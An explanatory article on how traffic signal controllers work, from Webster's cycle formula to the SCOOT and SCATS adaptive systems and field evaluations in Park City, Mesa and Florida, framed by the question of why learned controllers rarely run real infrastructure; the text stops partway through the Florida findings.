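# Why learned controllers rarely run real infrastructure, and what that says about trust in deployment

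## What does a traffic signal controller decide, and when is it learned?

A traffic signal controller is a small computer in a cabinet beside an intersection that sets which lights are green, in what order and for how long. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American handbook, describes it as essentially a machine that accepts requests for service and runs the lights by rules set by an engineer. Signals exist to keep crossing streams of traffic from conflicting. *The Use of Traffic Signals in Developing Cities* (Cannell and Gardner, 1996) counts 64 points where paths can conflict at a junction of two two-way roads, and signals can reduce that number to zero. They also reduce the junction's capacity, because some traffic has to wait while the rest moves, and much of signal engineering aims to keep that loss small.

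Engineers began automating traffic signals early. London's first signal, a gas-lit semaphore from 1868, exploded. New York had three-colour lights by 1918, and at the start of the 1930s American engineers tried to make signals respond to traffic by putting microphones at the roadside and asking drivers to sound their horns. Electrical and pneumatic detectors followed. Since the 1970s, computers have used live detector data to retime signals across whole districts, in systems such as SCATS, from Sydney, and SCOOT, from Britain. The Transport and Road Research Laboratory (1981) described SCOOT's traffic model and optimiser.

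Researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Almost all of these controllers have only ever run in a simulator. Why have so few run real signals, when cities have let software retime their lights for half a century? What evidence, guarantees and institutional steps does a transportation agency need before it lets a learned controller set its signals, and how did the few agencies that have done so reach that decision? Similar questions arise wherever someone wants AI agents, systems built on a general AI model that choose and carry out a series of actions, to operate critical equipment.

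### Phase, cycle, split and offset

A busy north-south road crosses a quieter east-west one in a country that drives on the right. A movement is one path through the crossing, such as northbound traffic turning left. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, count eight movements that need a signal here, one straight ahead and one left turn from each of the four approaches, with right turns free to go at any time. Only some of these can run together. Northbound and southbound traffic can go straight ahead at the same time, but a southbound driver turning left would cut across the northbound stream.

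A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. The simplest plan for this crossing has two phases, north-south and then east-west, with left-turning drivers waiting for a gap in the oncoming traffic. Where left turns are heavy, engineers add phases for them. (British engineers use "stage" for roughly what Americans call a phase, and keep "phase" for the signal that one set of movements receives.)

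The cycle is the time one full round of phases takes. The split is each phase's share of the cycle, in seconds or as a percentage, and it includes the yellow and the short all-red period that end the phase. The offset is the time shift between this signal's cycle and its neighbour's.

At each phase change, yellow and all-red together last three to six seconds, and the first drivers in a queue need a moment to react and accelerate. Traffic engineers call the sum of these unused seconds over a cycle "lost time."

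### How long should the cycle be?

A short cycle spends too much of each hour on changeovers. A long one keeps people waiting at red for a phase that has already cleared its queue. The usual way to settle the matter is a formula from the British researcher F. V. Webster, which estimates the cycle that gives the least total delay:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds and L is the lost time per cycle. Y measures how busy the intersection is. For each phase, an engineer divides the traffic arriving in the busiest lane by that lane's saturation flow, the rate at which it would discharge a queue if the light never turned red. Y is the sum of these ratios over all phases.

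Suppose our crossing loses 10 seconds per cycle to its two changeovers, and the ratios are 0.45 for north-south and 0.30 for east-west. Then Y is 0.75 and the cycle is (15 + 5) / 0.25, or 80 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves 70 seconds of green, which the engineer divides in proportion to the ratios, giving 42 seconds to north-south and 28 to east-west.

If a lane discharges 1,800 vehicles an hour on continuous green, or one every two seconds, a ratio of 0.45 means 810 vehicles arriving an hour, or 18 per cycle. A 42-second green can pass 21. On the east-west road, 12 vehicles arrive per cycle and 14 can leave. Both phases run at about 86% of capacity because the proportional rule loads them equally.

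The spare capacity is deliberate. With these flows, a 40-second cycle with 18 and 12 seconds of green would be just long enough to serve the average demand. But vehicles arrive in bunches, and at 40 seconds any cycle with one vehicle too many would leave a queue that later cycles could not clear. Engineers then round the formula's result to a convenient number. The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* recommends rounding up to the next multiple of five, so 62 seconds becomes 65.

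The formula's weak point is its denominator. 1 − Y is the share of the hour left over once every phase has had the least green it needs, and the lost time has to fit inside it. As traffic grows, that share shrinks towards nothing. With lost time still at 10 seconds:

| Y | Cycle from Webster's formula |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 s |
| 0.75 | 80 s |
| 0.85 | 133 s |
| 0.90 | 200 s |
| 0.95 | 400 s |
| 0.99 | 2,000 s (33 minutes) |

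The formula is undefined at Y = 1 and gives a negative cycle length above that, so agencies cap the cycle. The usual British cap of 120 seconds takes effect at a Y of about 0.83. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* notes that Webster meant his equations for isolated, fixed-time intersections whose demand stays below capacity.

That 2016 paper proposes a replacement to use in busier conditions, and reports that it cuts average delay per person by 6% at two-phase intersections and 22% at four-phase ones, compared with Webster's.

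Even with a better formula, delay stops being a usable target once demand exceeds capacity, because the queue grows with every cycle and the measured delay depends mostly on how long somebody keeps measuring. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* advises switching goals then. The first goal is to get as many vehicles as possible through the intersection, and when that fails, the goal is to hold the queues where they do least harm. The experienced engineers interviewed for the guidance generally did not use optimisation software for such cases, because the tools seemed insensitive to growing queues. Instead, they often spent days at the intersection. Any automatic controller has the same problem, because somebody has to choose what it should optimise, and the right choice changes with the traffic.

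Suppose the north-south road has another signal 400 metres north of the crossing. At 50 km/h a group of cars covers that distance in about 29 seconds, so an offset of 29 seconds gives northbound drivers a green on arrival. Wei and colleagues call this rule, distance divided by speed, the classic "green wave". Both signals must share one cycle length, normally the longer of the two, so the quieter intersection runs a cycle that does not suit it. The wave also favours one direction. Southbound cars that leave the second signal as it turns green reach the first one 58 seconds into its cycle, when its 42-second green is over, and wait 22 seconds. Other methods compromise between the two directions.

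### From the lamps to the control room

Coordination needs a shared clock and some link between cabinets, so a signal system has several layers. The lamps are the bottom layer. In American equipment they run on 120 volts while the controller works at 12 or 24, so relays called load switches power each lamp on the controller's command.

The controller, the next layer up, holds the timing settings, reads the detectors and decides which load switches to close. The conflict monitor, a separate device in the same cabinet, forces the intersection into a safe state, typically flashing red on all sides, when conflicting greens appear.

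The controller gets its data from detectors, many of which are wire loops in the road, while others are cameras, radar units or pedestrian push buttons. A detector can request a phase that is red or extend one that is green. A loop registers only the vehicle on top of it, and when a queue stops over it, the count drops just when demand is highest. The National Academies describe the usual correction, in which the software also measures the percentage of time the loop is covered and converts it into an equivalent number of vehicles.

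The layer above the cabinets is either a master controller in the field or central software, often in a traffic management centre. Timing plans usually stay stored in the local controllers, and the centre monitors faults, keeps their clocks synchronised and sends new settings. Operators and signal engineers are the top layer. They watch the system, change plans and decide what the software may alter.

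An optimiser, the program that searches for better timings, normally sits between the operators and the local controller. The National Academies describes two kinds. One computes a new cycle, split or offset and downloads it to the local controller, which then runs the new plan with its own detector logic. It searches only near the current settings, to avoid disruptive jumps and overreaction to a brief surge. If a split is now 15 seconds, for example, the search might cover 10 to 20. The other kind overrides the controller moment by moment, with commands to hold or end a green. It might compare hundreds of possible sequences for the next 60 seconds, carry out the first five seconds of the best one, and start again.

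In both arrangements the local controller still switches the lamps. A command to end a green cannot cut short the clearance time that follows, and engineers set the minimum and maximum greens, the largest permitted change, and what the optimiser may not alter, such as the order of phases. A trained rule can occupy the same position as the optimiser, so a rule's position in the system is little indication of whether it is learned.

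### Four kinds of control

Fixed-time control follows signal plans that engineers computed in advance for different times of day, such as the morning peak, midday and night. It needs no detectors, but it cannot respond to anything unplanned. It suits dense downtown grids, where coordinating neighbouring signals matters more than responding to demand at any one of them.

Actuated control uses detectors to extend or skip greens under fixed rules, which FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* sets out. A green first runs for its minimum, commonly 7 to 15 seconds on a large road. After that, each arriving vehicle restarts a short timer. If someone is waiting on another phase, the green ends when the timer runs out or, if vehicles keep coming, when it reaches a set maximum. The maximum also protects the other roads if a detector fails and reports traffic continuously. Modern American controllers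 are built for this mode, and engineers make them run fixed-time by setting the maximum to the desired green and placing a permanent call on every phase.

Plan selection falls between these and adaptive control. Software compares detector readings with stored traffic patterns and picks the closest plan from a library, without calculating a new one. Adaptive control keeps re-optimising cycle, split or offset from live data, using a method engineers wrote. It is still the less common choice. The National Academies advise agencies to try everything traditional control can do first, and consider traditional control more than adequate for most locations.

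A learned controller uses a decision rule fitted by training. This rule, called a policy, turns what the controller observes, such as queue lengths and the current phase, into an action, such as "keep this green" or "change". Wei and colleagues contrast this with conventional methods, in which an engineer models traffic using explicit assumptions, for instance that vehicles arrive at a steady rate, and derives the timing from them. Reinforcement learning instead lets the controller try actions and adjusts the rule according to the results. The handbook defines adaptive control as a system that does not run on time-of-day plans. That definition would cover both approaches, but it leaves out this difference, which matters to whoever has to approve the controller.

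That difference is where the rule came from, so a policy that is trained once and then frozen still counts as learned. Because freezing fixes its parameters, the same observation always produces the same preferences among actions, and the agency can test the exact version it will run. This is an advantage over a policy that keeps changing on the street. But nobody wrote the mapping from queues to green lights, and an engineer cannot check it line by line, as they could the actuated logic above. Confidence in it has to come from testing or from limits placed around it. An adaptive system is not learned in this sense, because engineers wrote the method that produces its timings, even though the timings change all day.

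A controller can use numbers fitted to data without being learned. Engineers have long measured saturation flows and put them into Webster's formula, and some plan-selection systems use statistical analysis to choose the weight of each detector. In both cases people wrote the structure of the decision and can say what each number means. A system that uses a trained model to count cars in camera images and passes the counts to a conventional optimiser is not a learned controller either, because its control is adaptive and only its perception is learned. Vendors who advertise "AI signals" do not always make clear whether a learned model chooses the green or only counts the cars.

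### Simulation only, pilot, routine operation

How far a controller has got is a separate matter from how it works, and three stages are enough to describe it.

A controller is at the *simulation only* stage until it has changed a real light or sign. This stage includes bench tests that connect a simulator to a real signal controller, and shadow tests, in which the software receives live data from the street but its outputs are not used. A shadow test can show what the controller would have done at a given moment, but not how traffic would have responded, because the queues in the data result from whatever system is actually in control.

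A *pilot* is a trial in which the controller's outputs change real lights or signs on a public road, for a limited period or at a limited set of sites. The previous control method is normally ready to take over again, and someone is expected to compare the two.

A controller is in *routine operation* when it is the agency's normal way of running those lights or signs, with no planned end date and with staff or contractors responsible for keeping it working. The number of intersections doesn't matter, so a trial across a hundred of them is still a pilot. The same controller can also be at different stages in different cities.

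## How do SCOOT and SCATS adapt signals?

The main difference between SCOOT and SCATS is where they place their detectors. SCOOT puts them at the far end of the street, so its software can predict a queue before the vehicles reach the light. SCATS puts them at the stop line, where they measure how fully traffic used the green that has just ended.

### Britain and New South Wales in the 1970s

Cities began connecting signals to central computers in the early 1960s, mostly to run fixed-time plans, and engineers soon tried to make the computers respond to traffic. Some systems chose among prepared plans based on current traffic, and later ones calculated new plans from current counts. The British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) reports that neither approach worked as well as changing plans by time of day, because the frequent plan changes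 disrupted traffic.

Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) explain in *SCOOT* that switching from one signal plan to another adds delay for two cycles or more, so a new plan has to run for at least ten or fifteen minutes to make up for that delay. The computer must therefore forecast traffic that far ahead, and random variation in the flow makes such forecasts poor.

Their employer, the Transport and Road Research Laboratory, began developing an alternative in 1973 with one engineer from each of three signal companies, Ferranti, GEC and Plessey. The aim was to outperform good, recent fixed-time plans without calculating any plans in advance. In a 1975 survey in Glasgow, the first version matched the fixed-time plans in the morning and off-peak, and raised average speeds by about 8% in the evening peak. Because of these results, the Department of Transport funded a version that any city could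 use. An improved SCOOT controlled 40 junctions in central Glasgow in 1979, and a trial in Coventry followed.

The road administration of New South Wales developed SCATS. *Learning from Corporate Memory or Using Myths to Support the Current Ideology*, a history published by AITPM, an Australian institute of traffic planners, credits the design to Arthur Sims, a former IBM employee whose first eight coordinated sites opened in inner Sydney in 1965. The engineers could not work out how to set signals based on when loops detected cars until Peter Lowrie suggested measuring the gaps between cars instead. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* dates the resulting system to 1974. *The Sydney coordinated adaptive traffic (SCAT) system philosophy and benefits* (Sims and Dobinson, 1980) presented it as a cheap way to improve arterial roads in a city where congestion had kept growing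 despite spending on new ones.

### SCOOT: predicting the queue

A SCOOT detector, usually a wire loop, sits as far upstream of the stop line as possible, ideally just past the previous signal. The software stores the detector's readings as a cyclic flow profile, a histogram of how traffic arrives over one cycle of the upstream signal. After every cycle it blends the new readings into the old ones, so one odd cycle changes the profile only slightly.

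The shape of the profile matters as much as the total number of vehicles. If most vehicles arrive in one dense group, a well-timed green can let the whole group through without stopping. If the same number arrive evenly, coordinating the two signals helps little. If they arrive in two separate groups per cycle, a single green can serve one but not both.

To predict a queue, the software shifts the profile forward by the cruise time, the average time a vehicle takes from the loop to the stop line, and spreads it slightly because drivers travel at different speeds. Vehicles due to arrive on red join the back of a modelled queue, and on green they leave it at the saturation flow. On the north-south road of our example crossing, 18 vehicles arriving evenly over an 80-second cycle leave a queue of eight or nine at the end of the 38-second red, which takes 31 seconds of green to clear.

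SCOOT's prediction goes wrong when a driver parks or turns off before the light, or when the queue discharges faster or slower than the stored figure. SCOOT has some checks for these errors. If stationary cars cover the loop while the modelled queue is still short of it, the model has probably underestimated the queue. A covered loop is also a sign that the queue may soon block the junction behind, and the software gives this more weight the longer the loop stays covered.

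Of the three optimisers that use the model, the split optimiser acts most often. A few seconds before each scheduled phase change, it compares making the change earlier, on time or later, and picks the option that gives the lowest degree of saturation on the most saturated approach. Degree of saturation is the arriving traffic as a share of the most that could pass during the green. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet gives the size of each shift as one to four seconds.

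Suppose our crossing is running its 42 and 28 seconds of green, traffic shifts so that 20 vehicles arrive on the north-south road and 11 on the east-west road, and each vehicle needs two seconds of green. With a step of four seconds the choice looks like this:

| End of north-south green | Greens, N-S and E-W | N-S saturation | E-W saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s earlier | 38 s and 32 s | 105% | 69% |
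| As scheduled | 42 s and 28 s | 95% | 79% |
| 4 s later | 46 s and 24 s | 87% | 92% |

The worst figures are 105%, 95% and 92%, so the optimiser extends the green by four seconds. Most of that extension lasts for one cycle only. The software adds a smaller change, say one second, to the stored timings, and the next cycle starts from 43 and 27 seconds. If 20 and 11 vehicles arrive again, a further four-second extension would bring the east-west road to 96%, whereas leaving the timing alone keeps the worst figure at 93%. The optimiser leaves it alone. (The real calculation also counts queues left over from earlier cycles and respects minimum greens.)

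Hunt and colleagues estimate that a 50-junction network makes about 6,000 such decisions an hour. Two-thirds change nothing, and the rest divide about equally between "earlier" and "later".

Once per cycle at each junction, the offset optimiser tests moving all the phase changes four seconds earlier or later. It keeps the option with the shortest modelled queues on the streets joining that junction to its neighbours. Engineers can add a penalty for stops, and a penalty equal to about 20 seconds of delay per stop roughly minimises fuel use. Because neighbouring junctions share streets, a change at one alters the calculation at the others. In Glasgow the optimiser reliably stayed near the best offset for each of these small groups of streets. The developers thought the whole network was probably near its best too, but could not establish this.

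The cycle optimiser adjusts the cycle length shared by a group of signals. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when cycles are rising quickly, it can change that length by 4, 8 or 16 seconds to keep the busiest junction about 90% saturated. Before the shift in traffic, our crossing was 86% saturated on an 80-second cycle. The optimiser would shorten this to 60 seconds, where greens of 30 and 20 seconds are 90% saturated. In 4-second steps, that would take 25 minutes.

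Quieter junctions may run two short cycles for each long one. A group of junctions might therefore lengthen its cycle from 64 to 80 seconds because two-thirds of them could then run 40-second cycles. Congestion does not directly affect cycle length, because a full street may need a longer cycle to gain capacity or a shorter one to shorten the red light, and the detector reading is the same in both cases.

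At any moment, SCOOT is in effect running a fixed-time plan, but it adjusts that plan gradually as traffic changes and never switches from one plan to another.

### SCATS: measuring the last green

SCATS has no model of the queue. It works from stop-line loops, typically 4.5 metres long, and the formula that turns their readings into a degree of saturation is the core of the system. Dublin City Council's McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, sets it out:

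DS = (g − (T − t·n)) / g

Here g is the green time, T is the total time during the green when no vehicle covered the loop, n is the number of vehicles that crossed, and t is the empty time per vehicle when the lane is flowing at its maximum. Some empty time is unavoidable, because even dense traffic has gaps. The formula subtracts the avoidable empty time from the green time and gives the remainder as a share of the green time.

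Suppose 18 vehicles cross during a 42-second green, the loop is empty for 24 seconds, and t, the gap each vehicle needs, is one second. The vehicles needed 18 seconds of gaps, so traffic left six seconds of green unused, and the degree of saturation is 36/42, or about 86%.

If a heavy queue crawls over the same loop and only 15 vehicles cross, but the loop is empty for just 10 seconds, the formula gives 47/42, or 112%. A simple count would have fallen from 18 to 15, as if demand had dropped, an error that Lowrie's use of gaps avoids.

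SCATS calibrates t automatically. It records each detector's highest flow and the average gap at that flow, updates both when it measures a new maximum, and raises an alarm if a day's peak flow is too far below the recorded maximum.

The older of SCATS's two methods for setting splits chooses from plans that engineers have entered. In McCann's example, the busiest lane of one approach is 67% saturated under a plan that gives its phase 50% of the cycle. A plan that gave it 55% would lower the predicted saturation to 67 × 50/55, or 61%. The software makes this calculation for every approach under every plan, then selects the plan with the lowest saturation on its most saturated approach. If the cross street were at 64% and its share of the cycle fell from 50% to 45%, its saturation would rise to 71%. That is higher than the current maximum of 67%, so SCATS would keep the current plan.

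The newer method changes the splits directly, by up to three percentage points per cycle. If the splits are 56% and 44% and the saturations are 82% and 70%, the best available change is to splits of 59% and 41%, which brings the predicted saturations to 78% and 75%.

Engineers set the cycle length according to saturation. In one Dublin group of signals, 88% saturation on the busiest main-road approach gives a 100-second cycle and 96% gives 120 seconds. Values in between are interpolated, so 90% gives 105 seconds. The actual cycle moves towards that figure gradually. Generally only traffic on main roads can lengthen the cycle, and above a set threshold all the additional time goes to the main-road phase.

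Offsets come from a library too, with one value for short cycles and one for long cycles in each plan. Dublin uses four plans between neighbouring groups of signals: night, evening peak, balanced and morning peak. The software multiplies each direction's flow by weights engineers set for each plan, then selects the plan with the highest total. With 1,250 vehicles an hour inbound and 810 outbound, the morning plan scores 125,000, the balanced plan 115,360 and the evening plan 81,000. Groups can also join ("marry" in SCATS jargon) and separate ("divorce") during the day. They may join, for instance, when their cycles come within ten seconds of each other.

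A regional computer, which can handle up to 250 intersections, chooses the cycle, splits and offsets. The roadside controller runs actuated control within those timings and enforces the safety timings, which the regional computer cannot change.

### When a detector or a line fails

A faulty detector does limited harm in SCOOT at first, because each decision changes the timings by only a few seconds, and the software usually identifies the fault and ignores the detector before the errors add up. If the software misses a decision, the stored timings stay in force. Version 3.1, released in 1996, could replace a failed detector's data with historical data from the same street, and version 4.2, released in 1998, could use data from elsewhere to estimate flows on a street without a working detector.

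SCATS raises an alarm, and where detection is faulty Dublin's engineers run the site on fixed-time plans.

In Britain, by contrast, detectors that feed the roadside controller directly normally fail "active", as though a vehicle or pedestrian were always there. Warwick, in *The effect of minor traffic signal faults on congestion and emissions*, a paper from Cumbria County Council, explains that a failed pedestrian detector extends the all-red period to its maximum, and a failed side-road detector keeps calling a green for the side road. Nobody is stranded, but the main road loses green time until the fault is fixed.

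When a communication link breaks, the signal controller is cut off from the central optimiser, and Dublin's SCATS sites fall back to one of two modes. In "Isolated" mode, the controller runs from its own detectors with its own minimum and maximum green times. In "Flexilink" mode, it runs a stored plan by its own clock, which keeps it in step with its neighbours.

Sites under SCOOT behave similarly. A typical British controller ranks its modes of operation and runs the highest one available. It follows commands from the centre while they arrive. When they stop, it switches to a stored coordinated plan if one is scheduled for that time, or otherwise to ordinary actuated control. In both systems, losing the computer reduces efficiency, but the lights keep changing in a safe order.

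### What engineers still set by hand

Engineers have to set up both systems. For SCOOT, they enter the cruise time and saturation flow of every street, the order of phases, the limits on the cycle, and the boundaries of each group of signals. In a step called validation, they then compare predicted queues with real ones and correct the figures. Hunt and colleagues left the order of phases to people because calculating the best one was complex and they suspected that an unpredictable order might cause accidents.

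Errors in these settings slowed traffic at two junctions in Coventry. Journeys through one took about 15% longer under SCOOT than under the old plans, because the data called for a right-turn phase in every cycle when traffic needed it only in the morning. After engineers corrected that and the saturation flows, the difference shrank to about 2%. At the other junction, someone had decided against running two short cycles, so each pedestrian request held up the main road for too long. Reversing that decision turned an 11% loss in the evening peak into a 3% gain. The optimiser worked as designed at both junctions, but it could not have found either mistake because both were in the data it took as given.

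SCATS calibrates its own maximum flow, but engineers enter the offsets, the split plans, the saturation levels that trigger longer cycles, and the weights for each direction in advance. They also choose which approaches may influence the cycle, and can scale any approach's saturation up or down. Main Roads Western Australia's *Signal Data Information for Modelling* lists the site timings that SCATS works within, including minimum and maximum green, yellow, all-red, and pedestrian walk and clearance times.

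AITPM stresses how much depends on this continuing work, down to the details of individual intersections. Some people close to the system feel that the New South Wales government has too few staff who understand it, and one thinks the system runs about 20% below its capability.

### Why did agencies accept them?

In hindsight, four features seem like reasons for a cautious agency to adopt these systems: signal timings change in small steps, engineers can inspect the method, stored plans provide a fallback, and coverage can expand one district at a time. All four are present in the history, but it is harder to show that they persuaded agencies.

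SCOOT's developers chose small steps mainly because they worked better. They said small steps avoid the delay of switching plans, remove the need for long forecasts, and limit the harm from faulty detectors. Only the last reason is about trust, and small steps don't guarantee safety. TRL Software, which now sells the system, lists in its *SCOOT Version History* a bug in which moving a phase change could cut a phase below its minimum length. A cap on each change gives little protection if the code that applies it is wrong, which is a good reason to enforce minimum greens in the roadside controller as well.

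There is better evidence that inspection mattered, at least in Sydney. Sims disliked a government section's 60-page analysis of his algorithm, and returned the next day with one page containing a graph and an equation. Officials spent three months checking the page before they accepted that he was right. Ken Dobinson, who became a director of the road department, spent hours with Sims until he understood what the system was meant to do. Brown's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* draws a similar lesson from SCATS, that simple, well-understood parts can achieve a lot.

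But technical staff sometimes agreed to keep developments from senior managers for political reasons, according to AITPM. Other countries, especially the United States, were slow to believe that Sydney had built a better system than theirs, even though anyone could check the equation.

The developers' own accounts cover fallback only briefly and give more attention to human override. Under New South Wales law only the police could turn off traffic lights, so officers had to be present in Sydney's control centre. The Los Angeles Times' *Sydney's Traffic Flows on High Tech* described how a controller in a helicopter and half a dozen engineers at consoles on the ground could each change any signal in the city. An experienced operator could adjust a setting from the air and watch the effect on the road.

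Gradual extension is the best documented of the four. SCOOT has numbered levels of optimisation, and its developers advised starting with no optimisation. Engineers first check the queue model while the signals run fixed-time, and may then turn on split optimisation one junction at a time, followed by offsets and finally the cycle. Melbourne tried SCATS in 1978, Victoria adopted it across the state in 1980, and by 2018 it ran more than 4,000 sets of signals there. Dublin started with 32 intersections in 1989, reached about 300 within ten years and had more than 750 by 2014. An agency that already trusted a system would also have expanded it as budgets allowed, so this pattern doesn't prove that going slowly created trust.

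There are two simpler alternatives to all of these reasons. SCOOT's funders had measurements from real streets showing a gain over fixed-time plans that the researchers had carefully prepared. The systems also saved work. A good set of fixed-time plans took one to two weeks of staff time per junction and went out of date within a few years. For a network of 24 signals, SCOOT therefore saved about a year of labour each time the plans would have needed replacing.

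The failure of a project called SCATS 2 also supports the case for continuity. Consultants started from scratch, under orders that kept the engineers of the working system from talking to them. AITPM does not explain the failure, but it lists the loss of experienced people among the main dangers to the original system.

Most of this testimony comes from people who built, sold or ran SCOOT and SCATS, and little of it comes from agencies that rejected them. With that caveat, three of the four features could be built around a learned controller as easily as an engineered one. The fourth, a single page that officials can check in three months, is much harder to produce for a trained policy.

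### Where they run now

The state of New South Wales still owns SCATS through its transport agency, Transport for NSW, which began looking into commercialising the system in 2019 and dropped the plan in 2021. The system's website, SCATS's *Move Smarter*, gives rounded totals of more than 60,000 intersections, 200 cities and 30 countries. The owner's more exact recent figures are over 63,000 intersections in 216 cities and 33 countries.

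SCOOT had reached 14 countries by 1995 (Bing and Carter, *SCOOT*, 1995). In 1999 it was in more than 170 towns and cities, and the research laboratory, by then a private company, owned it jointly with Siemens and Peek Traffic. TRL Software now puts the number of towns and cities at over 350 (*SCOOT*) and sells a version named SCOOT 8AI, which it says uses artificial intelligence to predict congestion and act before it forms. The company does not say whether a trained model chooses any signal timings or only forecasts traffic.

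London is replacing SCOOT with FUSION, which Transport for London developed with the signal company Yunex Traffic. Transport for London planned to have FUSION at 500 locations by the end of the 2025/26 financial year and at all 4,350 sites by the end of 2030/31.

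## How well has adaptive control worked on real streets?

Where engineers had kept the ordinary signal plans up to date, adaptive control has usually shortened trips along the main road by a few per cent, and on some roads not at all. Evaluators have recorded much larger gains, but many of the largest were on roads with outdated timings, where updating the ordinary plans might have achieved much of the same improvement.

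### Before-after and on-off studies

In a before-after study, a team measures traffic under the old signals and again after the agency installs and tunes the new system. The measurements come mostly from probe runs, in which someone repeatedly drives the length of the corridor with a stopwatch or a GPS logger. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* reviewed the published evaluations and found that almost all of them work this way and collect little data. When money is short, the runs cover only the peak hours, although adaptive control may help more at the edges of the peak, when demand varies. Observers count side-street queues by hand for as long as the budget lasts.

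Several months often pass between the two measurements, and traffic changes in that time for reasons unrelated to the signals, such as shops opening or schools closing for the summer. The old timings also get worse with age, by an estimated 3% a year.

Suppose the old plans are five years old and the 3% applies to delay. Delay is then about 16% higher than when the plans were new, so an adaptive system that performs only as well as a fresh plan will cut it by about 14%. In a before-after study, that whole reduction would be attributed to the new system, although an engineer could have achieved it by updating the plans with current traffic counts. With plans eight years old, the reduction wrongly attributed to the system is 21%.

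FHWA considers the quality of the signal timings being replaced the largest source of uncertainty about how much adaptive control helps. Reports of 90% fewer stops come from comparisons with badly configured or outdated plans, while reports of modest gains mostly come from comparisons with recently optimised ones. Both can be accurate for the streets studied, but comparing them is a misleading way for an agency to choose between two products.

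An on-off study avoids most of these problems. The agency installs the new system and then alternates between it and conventional plans, which most adaptive systems can run in the background. The road layout is the same in both conditions, and demand has only days or weeks to change. The main obstacle is political, because people outside the profession tend to think it unwise to turn off a technology on purpose, particularly one they have just paid for. The results also depend on the "off" plans, which someone has to write. If those plans are poor, the new system again looks better than it is.

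### Park City and Mesa

Utah's transportation department began installing SCATS in Park City, a ski resort with irregular traffic, in 2005. Martin and Stevanovic (2008), in *Adaptive Signal Control V*, planned to compare traffic before and after installation. After they had collected the "before" data, two more intersections received signals and a third gained a fourth arm, so the old data no longer matched the 14-signal network well. They instead compared a week with SCATS off, 9 to 15 September 2007, with the following week, when it was on. Their drivers made more than 500 runs along a 7.35-mile route.

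With SCATS on, the trip took 7.6% less time in the weekday morning peak, 3.9% less in the afternoon peak and 1.9% less at weekends. The weekend differences, and the northbound one in the afternoon, were too small to distinguish from chance. Drivers going straight on waited about two seconds less at an average intersection, on both main and side roads, but drivers turning left out of side roads waited about one second more.

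The percentage improvement depends on whether it is measured against travel time or delay. On the northbound morning trip, travel time fell from 907 seconds to 839, a saving of 68 seconds, or 7.5%. Delay fell by the same 68 seconds, from 335 to 267, or 20%.

The Park City test is useful because it compared SCATS with well-maintained conventional timings. Five state technicians adjusted those timings, visiting intersections about twice a month on average, and the consultants who installed SCATS had tuned it for more than a year. But the test lasted only one week in each condition, so anything unusual about either week affects the result.

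Kergaye, Stevanovic and Martin (2009), in *Comparison of Before–After Versus Off–On Adaptive Traffic Control Evaluations*, used the abandoned "before" data, by then two years old, to see what a before-after study would have concluded. The advantage of SCATS was less clear in that comparison. The "before" and "off" data were consistent only 62.5% of the time, even though both described conventional control on the same roads. New signals and changes in traffic over those two years had hidden part of the gain, so a before-after study can understate a benefit as well as inflate it.

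Mesa, Arizona, had run an adaptive system for more than a year when FHWA tested its evaluation method there. The city agreed to turn the system off and run ordinary coordinated plans on about 30 days. The on and off days alternated within two months and covered the days of the week about equally, which makes this a stronger design than Park City's.

Average travel times were about the same on five of the eight probe routes, slightly shorter under the coordinated plans on two, and shorter under adaptive control on one. Bluetooth readers, which recognise the same phone or car radio at two points, recorded thousands of trips on six other pairs of points. The coordinated plans did better on two pairs and adaptive control on one, and the other three were mixed or equal. The city could not have identified the running system from travel times, the measure that most evaluations rely on.

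Other measures did show a difference. On Power Road, the main street, the adaptive system made trips more predictable in one direction and less predictable in the other. The city had wanted smooth progression both ways and did not get it. Saturday signal data from a key intersection showed that the system had lengthened the cycle and reduced the main road's share of it, so that the various movements used their green time to a similar degree. FHWA notes that the software was designed to do this, so the optimiser was working, but on an objective that the city had not chosen. At one counter on Power Road, 3,000 vehicles also passed in less time under adaptive control, whatever the starting time during the day.

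Another Mesa result shows how percentages can mislead. At the quietest intersection, on Sundays, vehicles at times used the green over 60% more fully under adaptive control. But only one or two cars were arriving per phase, and the system was ending the green a little sooner after they had gone.

### Eight corridors in Florida

Florida's transportation department had adaptive systems installed on eight main roads and commissioned a before-after study of all of them, *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019). The study covered two commercial products. SynchroGreen, used on two of the roads, recalculates cycle, split and offset much as the older systems do. InSync, used on the other six, has no fixed cycle. When it doesn't have to let a group of cars through along the main road, it gives each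 waiting vehicle a token for every five seconds of waiting and picks the phases that keep the number of tokens low.

The study reports an average cut in travel time of 9.36%, but this excludes Newberry Road in Gainesville, where traffic got worse and the agency removed the system. A simple average of the published figures for each direction gives a cut of 8.6% without Newberry Road and 6.1% with it. Half of the 14 changes behind the 9.36% figure were not statistically significant even at the 10% level, which is unsurprising because some corridors had as few as five runs per period.

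Part of the gain came from making side-street drivers wait longer. At the two busiest intersections on each corridor, queues on the main road shrank by an average of 16% while queues on the side streets grew by 17%, though some of these percentages describe queues of only a few cars. About as many side-street vehicles got through as before. A study that measured only the main road would have missed the longer side-street queues.

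Newberry Road has 12 signals in 1.45 miles. Eastbound trips took 23% longer after adaptive control was installed, and in the afternoon peak they went from 2.6 times the free-flow travel time to 3.7 times. The signals are so close together that there was little room to detect approaching traffic. The road was also often saturated, and the staff said the system handled saturation worse than the old timing plans had. Complaints kept rising for 12 months. The staff told the researchers that they would still try adaptive control on a less congested road.

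From the eight corridors, Elefteriadou and colleagues derived a rough formula for where adaptive control pays:

Change in travel time = −0.455 + 0.046 × (signals per mile) + 0.479 × (old speed ÷ free-flow speed)

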